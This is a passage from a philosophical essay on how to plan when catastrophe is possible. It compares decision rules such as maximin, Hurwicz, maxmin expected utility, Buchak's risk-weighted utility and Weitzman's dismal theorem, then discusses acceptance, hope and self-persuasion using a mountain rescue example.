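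One reader objected that people wear seat belts and avoid smoking to escape dangers far less likely than 50%, so a bad outcome doesn't have to be probable to deserve attention. Barak agreed where people have some control, and recommended common-sense precautions. Another thought he had missed that young people were frightened less by the chance of extinction than by not knowing which future to prepare for if humanity survives. Few young people have enough money to hedge against all the possibilities. The second objection is a serious problem for his advice, because the 1 − X he tells people to focus on includes both mass unemployment and universal wealth, which call for different decisions about training, work and savings.

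Barak's rule is good advice about what to worry about, since worrying about an uncontrollable X does nothing to lower it. But a saver still has to include X in her calculation, because money she spends this year benefits her even if the catastrophe comes later.

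## Position four: give the worst outcomes extra weight

A saver who multiplies each benefit by the chance of enjoying it weights a catastrophe by its probability. People who hold the fourth position think a planner may give bad outcomes more weight than that, and sometimes should. She can do this when she compares plans, without believing that bad outcomes are more likely than the evidence suggests. Decision theorists have worked out several rules for assigning the extra weight.

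Suppose a group has to choose between a bold plan and a cautious one, and the results depend on how the next decade goes:

| | Bad decade (20%) | Middling decade (50%) | Good decade (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold plan** | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| **Cautious plan** | 30 | 45 | 50 |

The bold plan has an expected utility of 60 and the cautious plan has 43.5, so a group that maximises expected utility should choose the bold plan.

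### Maximin and the Hurwicz rule

A planner who uses maximin looks at the worst outcome of each plan and picks the plan whose worst outcome is best. Here she picks the cautious plan, because 30 is better than 0. She needs no probabilities and only has to rank the outcomes, not measure them. The rule is meant for people who can't say how likely the states are. The statistician Abraham Wald defended it as "a reasonable solution" when the experimenter has no prior probabilities or doesn't know them.

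Maximin is much harder to defend when the probabilities are known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares a plan that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. The planner gives up about 8 units of expected utility to avoid a 1% chance of being one unit worse off.

The worst outcome isn't always the catastrophe. In Nadia's pension decision, the worst outcome is a poor old age, which she risks only by spending her money now. So under maximin she should save, however unlikely civilisation is to last.

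The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise. The planner chooses an optimism index α between 0 and 1 and gives each plan this score:

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome)

The bold plan scores 100α and the cautious plan scores 30 + 20α, so she should be bold if α is above 0.375. An index of 0 gives maximin, and an index of 1 considers only the best outcome. The case for the rule is that someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no more reason to focus on the worst outcome than on the best, so her temperament has to set the balance. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts the rule as conservative only in certain settings, which makes sense because it is reckless when the index is high.

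The Hurwicz rule's main weakness is that it ignores every result between the best and the worst. If the bold plan's result in a middling decade fell from 60 to 1, its Hurwicz score would stay the same, even though a middling decade has a 50% chance.

### A range of probabilities

Most planners know something about the probabilities but can't settle on exact figures. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed a rule for such planners in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They started from an example by Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had turned down his pension.

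One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportion. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think black has less than a 50% chance in the second, and the same reasoning applies to red.

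Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by saying that she considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose she thinks the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% black. Measured in dollars, either bet on that urn has a lowest expected utility of $40, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn.

They defend the rule by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she follows it. Two of the conditions are unusual. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed result never reverses her preference between them. The second is that if she finds two options equally good, she finds a mixture of them at least as good as either, which allows her to value hedging. For example, if she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, she has exactly a 50% chance of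 winning whatever the urn contains.

Suppose the group choosing between the bold and cautious plans is unsure how likely a bad decade is, but thinks that if the decade isn't bad, the odds are five to three that it will be middling rather than good. If the chance of a bad decade is somewhere between 10% and 40%, the bold plan is worth at least 45 and the cautious plan at least 40.1, so the group should still be bold. If the range extends to 60%, the minimums are 30 and 36.75, so the group should be cautious. The cautious plan becomes the better choice when the top of the range passes about 48%, and the bottom of the range makes no difference.

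Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the set contains a single probability distribution, and to maximin when it contains every possible distribution. The conditions in the proof don't determine how wide the set should be, so the planner still has to decide.

Chambers and Melkonyan (2016), in *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy*, compared this rule with one that doesn't assume a planner can rank every pair of options. They found that people could reach opposite recommendations on climate policy even if they agreed about the degree of uncertainty, society's attitude to risk and how much to discount the future.

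### Caution when the odds are known

The philosopher Lara Buchak goes further. She thinks it can be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight even when you know all the probabilities. Suppose you value a career as a successful musician at 10, a career as a successful lawyer at 1, and failure at either at 0. You have a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has a slightly higher expected utility (1 versus 0.99). But you have only one life, and Buchak thinks it is reasonable to choose law anyway (*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, 2019).

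Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, treats a plan as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the formula. If a plan's outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ, in order from worst to best, its value is:

u₁ + Σ r(chance of getting at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), adding from i = 2 to n

The risk function r turns each probability into a weight. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that occur in only some futures count for less, and the agent discounts them more steeply the less likely they are.

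The bold plan guarantees nothing, has an 80% chance of an improvement of 60, and has a 30% chance of 40 more. With r(p) = p², the two plans are worth:

- **Bold:** 0 + 0.8² × 60 + 0.3² × 40 = 42
- **Cautious:** 30 + 0.8² × 15 + 0.3² × 5 = 40.05

The bold plan narrowly wins, but with r(p) = p³ the cautious plan is worth more, at 37.8 against 31.8. Using p² is like running a plan twice and counting only the worse result, and using p³ is like running it three times and counting only the worst.

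Buchak allows different risk functions because, in her view, people choosing between gambles have two aims. They want to be prudent, by making sure that the bad cases aren't too bad or too likely, and venturesome, by making sure that the good cases are very good. She thinks no argument can show that one aim matters more than the other, so it is up to each person to decide how to trade them off.

Buchak does limit which attitudes to risk are reasonable. It would be unreasonable to choose law with a 98% chance of success in music, or to choose music with a 0.1% chance. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the outcomes at most about five times as much as the better half. The function p³ exceeds that limit, with a ratio of seven to one. But the group switches to the cautious plan at an exponent of about 2.2, where the ratio is only 3.6 to one, so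 on her view the group could reasonably choose either plan.

Attitudes to risk matter less when people can repeat a gamble. Suppose someone can choose between a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing and a guaranteed $4. If she values each dollar equally but weights a probability p of doing better as p², she would refuse a single toss, which is worth only $2.50 to her. But a hundred tosses will almost certainly pay close to $500, so she would choose them over a guaranteed $400. Nobody can average out the risk of extinction in this way, or learn from an extinction and try again. People who agree about all the probabilities and utilities can therefore still disagree about how to deal with such a risk.

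Buchak's climate example illustrates this. Two policies have these effects on future people:

| | Chance of drastic climate change | Value if it happens | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industrious policy** | 5% | −10,000 | 500 |
| **Precautionary policy** | 1% | −10,000 | 0 |

The industrious policy has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100 for the precautionary policy. With an exponent of 2.5, the precautionary policy is better, at about −248 against −764. Any exponent above about 1.2 favors precaution, so even slight caution reverses the choice.

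Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, such as future people, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late. Buchak admits that she can't fully explain why caution should be the default. If she is right, a government has to be more careful with other people's survival than any of its members has to be with their own.

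### When it makes sense to look only at the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a limited use of maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He takes most of his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for his principles of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner thinks maximin is plausible when:

- the planner can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or her estimates are extremely insecure;
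- she cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee;
- the plans that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes she considers are realistic threats.

The group's choice doesn't meet the second condition, because the group values outcomes of 60 and 100 far above the guaranteed 30. But suppose the bold plan yielded 0, 32 or 34 and the cautious plan yielded 30, 31 or 32. If the odds of a middling decade against a good one stay at five to three, the cautious plan has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of a bad decade is above about 4.4%. The group could then choose correctly without an exact probability, as long as it knew the danger was realistic. Probably the best reason to accept Gardiner's conditions is that, where they hold, maximin usually agrees with expected utility and the planner doesn't need figures she can't get.

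Few real decisions meet Gardiner's conditions. Buchak objects that the results of most climate policies differ in important ways even if there is no disaster. If the rule includes Gardiner's second condition, it doesn't apply to these policies, and if it doesn't include that condition, planners who use the rule will ignore large costs and benefits. Gardiner expects such disagreement. He thinks arguments about precautions against climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

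*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges his claim that a single principle matches our intuitions about the main cases, and suggests that a handful of practices from navigation together match them better. That seems plausible for a ship's captain, who can slow down, post a lookout or keep further from the rocks without needing one rule to cover all three.

### When thin data dominate the calculation

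The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly cautious conclusion without giving up expected utility. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that a small and poorly understood chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the choice of discount rate.

His argument starts from the familiar idea that people value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. In his model, the value of that unit is C⁻ᶯ, where C is their consumption and η measures their aversion to risk. The value today of a guaranteed extra unit in the future therefore depends on the average of C⁻ᶯ over all possible futures. If η is 2, each one-unit fall in the natural logarithm of consumption multiplies the value of the extra unit by about 7.4. The average stays finite only if the probabilities of larger losses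 shrink fast enough to offset this growth.

The probabilities of extreme losses shrink fast enough if the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution and the planner knows how widely it spreads. But she has to estimate the spread from limited data, and there are hardly any data on extreme disasters. When she averages over all the spreads that might be correct, she gets a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the loss, measured in logarithms. Between a loss of 10 and a loss of 11, the probability falls by about a third while the value of an extra unit rises more than sevenfold. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, and it remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

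Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is an argument against ignoring tiny probabilities of catastrophe because they are speculative. Weitzman (2007) argued in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* that, other things being equal, the more uncertain these probabilities are, the more seriously someone who maximises expected utility has to take them.

To illustrate, he used 22 studies of how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and allowed for further greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and elsewhere. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance that they would rise by more than 20°C. He called these estimates wildly uncertain, and they look high now that climate scientists have narrowed the range of likely warming. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, but it does require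 the tail to stay fat.

Nobody would give up everything for one more unit of future consumption, so Weitzman capped that unit's value. The cap represents how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of losing civilisation or the natural world. It makes the sum finite, but the answer depends heavily on where the cap is set. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe counts for 1 unit if the catastrophe is treated as a loss of a million units, and for 1,000 units if it is treated as a loss of a billion.

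William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, objected that the theorem makes the expected loss unlimited only "under limited conditions" on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. If the tail is thin enough, or if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also worried that taking the theorem literally would paralyse people with anxiety, since they could imagine any number of other disasters with a small and uncertain chance.

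In a 2011 symposium with Nordhaus and Weitzman, Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for the value of the extra unit to rise without limit as people grow poorer. If that value has a limit, the average is finite even when the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. Planners then can't decide how much to spend from the shape of the tail alone, and have to examine how much damage they expect and how bad it would be.

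These replies refute the strongest reading of the theorem, that society should give up nearly everything to reduce one risk. A weaker version still holds, because an analyst who cuts off the tail for lack of data is assuming that the tail doesn't matter. Weitzman (2011) seemed content with that version, saying he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

### When every plan can end in the same catastrophe

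Maximin runs into trouble in exactly the cases that worry people most. Suppose the group learns of a separate 60% chance of a catastrophe that would reduce either plan to 0, whatever the decade would otherwise have been like. The worst outcome of both plans is now 0, so maximin ranks them equal. The other rules react very differently:

| Rule | Choice without the catastrophe | Choice with a 60% chance of catastrophe |
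|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility** | Bold (60 against 43.5) | Bold (24 against 17.4) |
| **Maximin** | Cautious (30 against 0) | Tie (0 against 0) |
| **Hurwicz, with an index of 0.25** | Cautious (35 against 25) | Bold (25 against 12.5) |
| **Buchak, with p²** | Bold (42 against 40.1) | Bold (6.7 against 6.4) |
| **Buchak, with p³** | Cautious (37.8 against 31.8) | Cautious (2.4 against 2.0) |

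The Hurwicz rule gives the strangest result. Once every plan has the same worst outcome, the rule ranks plans only by their best outcomes, so a planner with any optimism at all chooses as a complete optimist would. Learning of a danger she can do nothing about can therefore make a cautious planner choose more boldly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does better, but it can't always rank the plans. If the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 40% and 80%, the group compares the plans at 80% and can still rank them. If the group can't rule out that catastrophe is certain, both plans have a guaranteed minimum of 0 and tie again. Even a planner who thinks certain catastrophe is very unlikely gets no guidance if her set of probabilities includes it.

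An obvious way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. In a bad decade, the bold plan still yields 0 and the cautious plan yields 30, so the cautious plan again ranks higher. This amounts to planning on survival and applying maximin to the remaining futures.

Maximin works badly when the choice of plan changes the odds of the worst outcome. Both of Buchak's climate policies can end at −10,000, so maximin ranks them equal, although the industrious policy makes that outcome five times as likely as the precautionary one does. The tie-break compares the next-worst outcomes, which are 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one, so it selects the industrious policy. But suppose the planner separates the futures in which catastrophe happens under either policy from those in which only precaution prevents it. In her second-worst state, the industrious policy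 now yields −10,000 and the precautionary one yields 0, so the tie-break selects precaution. She would have to accept almost any sacrifice for precaution, even if it prevented catastrophe in only one future in a million. The tie-break therefore selects different policies for the same problem depending on how she groups the futures, and she can't correct this without considering how likely each state is.

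Even when there is no tie, the hopeless futures can end up deciding everything. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Losing the lake costs 12 and harming the animals costs 5:

| | Treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
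| **Treat the lake** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because treatment would make matters slightly worse if the lake is going to die anyway. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. Someone who holds the first position would call it the wrong choice, because the decision whether to try depends only on the one state in which nobody can save the lake.

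Another rule, minimax regret, avoids this. For each state, the planner calculates how far each act falls short of the best act available, then picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. Treating the lake falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so she should treat it. A state in which every act does equally badly produces no shortfall, so it doesn't affect the choice. But this rule also ignores probabilities. Under it, the group should choose the bold plan because the cautious plan falls 50 short in a good decade, even if a good decade had only a 1% chance.

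Buchak's rule keeps the probabilities, and with a risk function such as p² or p³, an unavoidable risk of catastrophe never changes the order of the plans, because it shrinks every plan's advantage over the catastrophic outcome by the same factor. Other cautious risk functions, such as r(p) = p/(2 − p), can change the order. Suppose one plan is certain to yield 50, and another has a 60% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. With this function, the safe plan is better, 50 against 42.9. If there is also a 90% chance of a catastrophe that reduces either plan to nothing, the gamble becomes better, 3.1 against 2.6, because the safe plan no longer guarantees 50. A planner with this attitude can't use the first position's shortcut of ranking her plans as if she will survive, even though her choice affects neither the odds of the catastrophe nor what she is left with if it happens.

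### Precautions that are dangerous themselves

In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue that climate policy rarely offers the kind of choice that makes precaution simple, between a safe, cheap option and one that might be disastrous. Rawls could stipulate two well-defined options, one with an acceptable worst case, because he was describing a thought experiment. Governments that want to stop using fossil fuels cannot assume that their options are well defined or that any of them has an acceptable worst case.

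Fertiliser made from natural gas helps to feed billions of people, and Steigleder and colleagues fear that moving away from fossil fuels too fast, or in the wrong way, could leave poor countries without the energy they need to develop. They don't deny that climate change could be catastrophic, but they object that a principle aimed at preventing one catastrophe makes any delay in giving up fossil fuels look unacceptable, when some delay may be necessary to avoid another.

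The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general version of this objection. He argued that if we must prevent every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, then regulating and not regulating are both forbidden, since each carries some risk. Defenders of precaution answer that their principles usually apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it requires someone to compare the two risks, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

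Precaution can come out worse even for a very cautious planner, because she must also give extra weight to the worst outcomes her precautions might cause. Suppose Buchak's precautionary policy had a 3% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, independent of the climate. The total risk of catastrophe would be about 4%, still lower than the industrious policy's 5%. But with an exponent of 2.5, the precautionary policy would be worth about −963, compared with −764 for the industrious one.

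## Must a planner believe the favourable assumption?

A cautious planner can give bad outcomes extra weight without believing they are likely. A hopeful planner seems to have a harder task, because her plan relies on an assumption she thinks is probably false, and she may have to follow that plan for years. Some people conclude that she has to talk herself into believing the assumption. Others think she can plan as if it were true while still doubting it.

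Suppose a mountain rescue team has a 5% chance of reaching four stranded climbers before they freeze. The team can also carry a tent, a stove and food, in case it fails and has to spend the night on the mountain, but the extra weight cuts its chance of success to 4%. If the team fails, the chance that a rescuer dies is 20% without these supplies and 2% with them.

| | Chance of success | Climbers saved, on average | Rescuers lost, on average | Net lives saved |
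|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Travel light** | 5% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| **Carry supplies** | 4% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

So the team should go, and it should carry the supplies. If it considered only the futures in which it succeeds, it would leave the supplies behind, since a team that gets there in time doesn't need a tent. The card player could ignore the draws that lost either way because all her losses were equally bad, but some of the team's possible failures are worse than others.

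The team also has to climb for hours through deep snow, knowing it will probably fail. If it becomes discouraged, its chance of success with the supplies might drop from 4% to 2%, and the attempt would be worth 0.06 lives instead of 0.14. It needs a state of mind that keeps it climbing hard but doesn't lead it to leave the tent behind.

### Taking something for granted

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks people routinely plan on assumptions they may not believe. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argued that practical reasoning relies on acceptance as well as belief, and that what a person accepts can change from one context to another.

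In one of his examples, someone is deciding whether to do a construction project all at once or in two stages. The carpenter, the plumber and others can each give only a range of possible costs. To be safe, the planner takes for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range when working out whether there is enough money. The same planner would reason differently in a bet on the total cost, where the closer guess wins. The evidence about the costs is the same in both cases, but in the bet guessing too low is no worse than guessing too high, while in the project it may mean running out of money halfway through.

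A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she is in court and drop the assumption at brunch with her friends. Belief doesn't vary with context like this. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes it as a more or less automatic response to evidence, which people can't simply choose. It would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun.

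People seem to demand more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. Lynch (2022) argues in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* that the stakes most likely affect what people accept rather than what they believe.

Bratman's example of a soldier is closer to planning under threat of catastrophe. In the morning the soldier writes a letter saying he doubts he will survive the day. Then he plans his tour of the battlefield, taking it for granted that he will be there to carry it out. Bratman defends this by arguing that the soldier couldn't plan the day at all without assuming it.

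Another defence of the first position is that the soldier's plans for the afternoon make no difference if he dies at noon, so he can base them on the futures in which he is still alive. He writes the letter in case he dies, and for that he uses his real estimate of the risk. But he can't assume he will survive when choosing between a safe road and an exposed one, because that choice affects whether he does.

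In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri doubts that examples like these require a separate attitude called acceptance. On his view, ordinary beliefs and goals fully explain them. The builder thinks very high costs are unlikely but possible, and badly wants to avoid financial trouble. The soldier wants to do his duty, and thinks that giving in to despair would stop him. If he cared less about duty and tended to brood, it might be reasonable for him to lie low in a trench.

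Paglieri could argue well that the rescue team doesn't need acceptance to decide what to pack, since the table gives the answer using only probabilities and the value of lives. But his objection doesn't support the view that a planner must believe her favourable assumption. Although he and Bratman disagree about how to describe the soldier's state of mind, neither thinks the soldier has to believe he will survive.

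### Hope as the counterpart of precaution

The team can see from a table that it should go and still lack the will to keep climbing. Pettit (2004) argues in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* that hope can supply that will, and that it works much like precaution.

He starts with common advice for people having a house renovated. Once they have agreed a price of $100,000 with the builder, they should make all their other plans as if the renovation will cost about $110,000. They don't need to change their belief about the price.

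They could get the same result by keeping their probabilities and giving more weight to how bad an overrun would be. Pettit prefers the simple figure because few people know their own probabilities and utilities well enough to do that calculation, and because its result would change with every piece of news. Someone who has settled on $110,000 keeps using that figure even if some material gets cheaper.

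In its weakest sense, hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. Pettit is interested in a more substantial kind of hope, in which you act as if the thing will happen, or has a good chance of happening, when you would otherwise lose heart. This kind of hope protects people from giving up, much as precaution protects them from an outcome they fear.

Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they stop trying properly, and their real chance falls below 10%. Pettit thinks hope can restore their chance to 10%, but he doesn't say hope will raise it to 50%. Hope would give the rescue team its full 4% chance instead of 2%.

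Hope can also be useful when the outcome is beyond anyone's control. Someone who expects a war may be too discouraged to pursue things she could still achieve. Acting hopefully may stop her from wasting the years before the war.

Pettit thinks people also need hope when they act as a group. Each rescuer will exert herself only if she expects the others to, and none can be sure they will. Pettit suggests that groups get round this problem by openly agreeing to act as if everyone will do her part and the effort will succeed. These groups tend to fall apart when members go back to relying on their private doubts.

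The team can plan this way without deceiving itself. It can admit that it will probably fail and still climb as if it will succeed. It can also assume failure when packing and success when climbing, because using contradictory assumptions for different decisions doesn't require believing both.

But Pettit allows that a hopeful person may ask others not to take her through the discouraging evidence, because her hope might not survive it. That may be sensible for a patient who has already settled on a treatment, but a team leader who has to decide at two o'clock whether to turn back could endanger the team by avoiding that evidence.

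Some philosophers doubt that a person has seriously decided to do something unless she believes she will do it. If they are right, anyone who seriously decides to do something very difficult must believe against the evidence. Rioux argues that hope can accompany a serious decision instead, and that it can motivate the same commitment. (Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, in their work on grit, suggest that belief itself may reasonably respond more slowly to discouraging evidence.)

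### When believing changes the odds

Believing that you will succeed sometimes seems to help. In *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, Lee (1999) uses a case from "The Sentiment of Rationality", an essay by the American philosopher William James that also appears in *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897).

James imagines climbing in the Alps and getting into a position he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he feels hopeful and confident that he will succeed, this will steady his feet. But if he is afraid, or has just read *The Ethics of Belief*, in which William Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

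Suppose a climber in this position has an 80% chance of making the leap if she is confident and a 40% chance if she isn't. If she believes she will probably make it, she is right, and if she believes she will probably fall, she is right about that too. Both beliefs fit the evidence as long as she counts her own state of mind as part of it, so she may as well hold the one that helps her.

The rescue team can't use this argument. Believing it will succeed may be useful, since confidence might double its chance of success from 2% to 4%, but the belief would still be wrong 96% of the time.

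James's climber also has no other way out, so confidence can't lead her into a bad choice. With a helicopter 60% likely to reach her in time, she should jump if confidence would give her an 80% chance of making the leap, but wait if it would give her only a 50% chance. If she were already certain of making the leap, she would jump in both cases. She should therefore compare waiting with jumping first, using the chance she would have if she were confident, and work on her confidence only if she decides to jump.

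In other cases, belief can't affect the outcome. Confidence doesn't change the order of a deck of cards or repair a snow bridge that collapsed last night. In most real undertakings, belief affects some of the conditions for success but not others. Suppose the rescuers can succeed only if a storm holds off, which has a 10% chance. If the storm holds off, a team carrying supplies has a 40% chance of arriving in time if it climbs wholeheartedly and a 20% chance if it has lost heart. The overall chances of success are then 4% and 2%.

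Confidence can raise the team's 20% chance of arriving in time if the weather holds, but not the 10% chance that the weather holds. Even if the team always arrived in time when the weather held, it would succeed only one time in ten. People who talk themselves into believing that a plan will work usually become confident about every part of it, including the parts they can't affect.

James credits "hope and confidence" with steadying the climber's feet, but it isn't clear that she needs both. If acting as if she will make the leap is enough to steady them, she needs only Pettit's kind of hope, not the belief that she will make it. Whether it is enough is a psychological question, and the answer may well differ from person to person.

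### Deliberate self-persuasion

Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, once thought that acting on accurate beliefs was not enough for him. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), he argued that people can't directly control their motivation and that a false belief can sometimes supply it. He kept several such beliefs in what he called mental compartments. One was that he could understand anything. On reflection, he thought this was moderately likely, but he treated it as certain when he faced a hard technical problem.

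Another was that his willpower never ran out. He knew it did, but he found that telling himself it didn't helped him keep studying, and worked better than the more accurate thought that it hadn't run out yet.

Soares went further with his beliefs about AI. He wanted to specialise in the danger from it, and he thought specialists did more good than people who divided their time. If one problem deserves 30% of the world's research effort, he argued, it is better for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for every researcher to give it 30% of her time. But a researcher who feels that her problem is only 30% of what matters will be tempted to work on the others too. Soares therefore made himself feel intuitively that disaster was only fifteen years away, although his considered estimate was decades, with a lot of uncertainty.

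People can use self-persuasion to exaggerate a danger as well as a chance of success. Soares warned that convincing your intuitions of something you disavow could cause guilt and intense stress, and he didn't generally recommend it. He told readers who kept false beliefs in compartments to check those beliefs against their real ones and not let them leak out.

The best reply came a few months later in *A Dialogue on Doublethink* (2014), whose author had used similar techniques with some success. The author used to be late for everything, but learned to believe in a false, earlier deadline and forget the real one, so that a 2:30 flight became a 2:00 flight. This worked for meetings too, except that the author nearly left a few of them before the real starting time, believing the other person wasn't coming. The author fixed this by scheduling messages to arrive at the believed starting time,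 saying that ten minutes were left.

The author eventually gave up these methods, partly because nothing ensures that a person will use the false belief only where it helps. Someone who believes both that driving is dangerous and that she is perfectly safe may act on the second belief when driving at night in the rain.

The other reason was that deliberate false beliefs had weakened the author's general habit of noticing signs of being wrong and acting on them. The author used to do this a couple of times a week, but did it several times a day after giving up self-deception. People who sometimes ignore such signs on purpose have to pause over each one to decide whether to look into it, and by then they may have missed it. The author admits that giving up self-deception also had a drawback, which is now sometimes being late.

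Soares was not convinced at the time. He replied that many people he had met reasoned better than he did but were held back by a lack of motivation. This is a serious point, because an accurate estimate is little use to someone who can't get herself to act on it. But he has since disclaimed it in a note added to his post, where he says that people can get all the same benefits without compromising the accuracy of their beliefs.

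The evidence on both sides is personal experience, but the rescue team example shows that the argument depends on how likely belief is to change the team's preparations. Suppose that really believing in success would raise the team's chance by one percentage point, whether or not it took the supplies. If the team still packed them, its chance would be 5% and the attempt would be worth 0.18 lives, compared with 0.14 if it only acted hopefully. If the belief made the team leave the supplies behind, the attempt would be worth only 0.05 lives. The team therefore does better to persuade itself as long as the chance that this changes what it packs is less than about 31%.

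The team could get round that problem by packing first and persuading itself afterwards, but the belief could affect other decisions too. A leader who is sure of success may tell the base there is no need to send a second team. When cloud comes over the ridge at midday, she may think it will soon pass. She can't judge that before she leaves, because she hasn't seen the cloud yet.

One false belief also tends to require others. *Dark Side Epistemology* gives the example of someone who picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. The geologist may know from its appearance that it didn't. Similarly, a team that must keep believing it will arrive by nightfall may have to reject what it learns from its watch, altimeter and the weather forecast.

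### What keeps acceptance safe

Acceptance avoids these problems only if the planner limits which decisions she uses it in. If she took success for granted in every decision, she would leave the tent behind, just as a believer would. Yudkowsky's charge of stepping out of reality would then apply to her conduct, even if she had no false beliefs.

A planner can therefore safely take success for granted only in decisions that would come out the same if she also took possible failure into account. The rescuers can do this when they decide who should break the trail or how to share out the medical kit. They shouldn't do it when they decide what to pack, what to tell the base or whether to go on. Similarly, Nadia can accept that civilisation will last while she works out the details of the twenty-five-year project, but not when she is choosing between it and the five-year one.

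She also needs a separate, honest estimate for decisions outside that scope. Wedgwood argues in *Outright Belief* that any finite agent needs two sets of credences anyway. Decision theory requires her to treat some claims as certain when choosing, although she can't have enough justification to be that sure of them. She therefore needs a second, theoretical set to track how well justified each claim is.

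Writing the honest estimate down or giving it to somebody else may help. Soter thinks acceptance works by blocking a belief's usual effects on reasoning and action, using the same mental mechanisms people use to control their responses to emotions. If so, acceptance probably takes effort and can fail, especially in people who are cold and tired. A colleague at the base who has the weather reports and isn't trying to stay hopeful is better placed to update the estimate.

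Finally, she needs a condition for dropping the assumption. Pettit holds that a hopeful assumption should stay fixed as the evidence changes, since a team that reconsidered at every gust of wind would gain little from hope. A condition set in advance need not conflict with this view. If the rescuers agree before they leave to turn back unless they reach the ridge by two o'clock, they can ignore the gusts and still respond to the news that matters most.

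When the team should turn back depends on what they are carrying. Suppose they could still do so safely. If they have the supplies, it is worth going on while their chance of success is above about 0.5%. If they are travelling light, it has to be above about 4.8%. They set out with only a 5% chance, so without the supplies they should turn back after almost any bad news, whereas a team that prepared for failure can keep trying for much longer.

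## Is the bad outcome independent of what people do?

The rescuers' chance of success depends partly on what they carry and how hard they climb, and partly on whether a storm comes, which they can't affect. People who expect a catastrophe often talk as if nothing anyone does could change the chance of it. If they are right, a planner meets one condition for planning on survival, which is that her acts don't change the chance of catastrophe. But some people reach the view that their acts make no difference through a bad argument that is more than two thousand years old.

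### The doctor and the air-raid shelter

The Idle Argument was aimed at the Stoics, who believed that fate settles everything. Cicero's *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942) gives it as follows. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without fate, by supposing instead that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

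The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some events are tied to their causes. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, you may be fated to call the doctor and to recover because you called.

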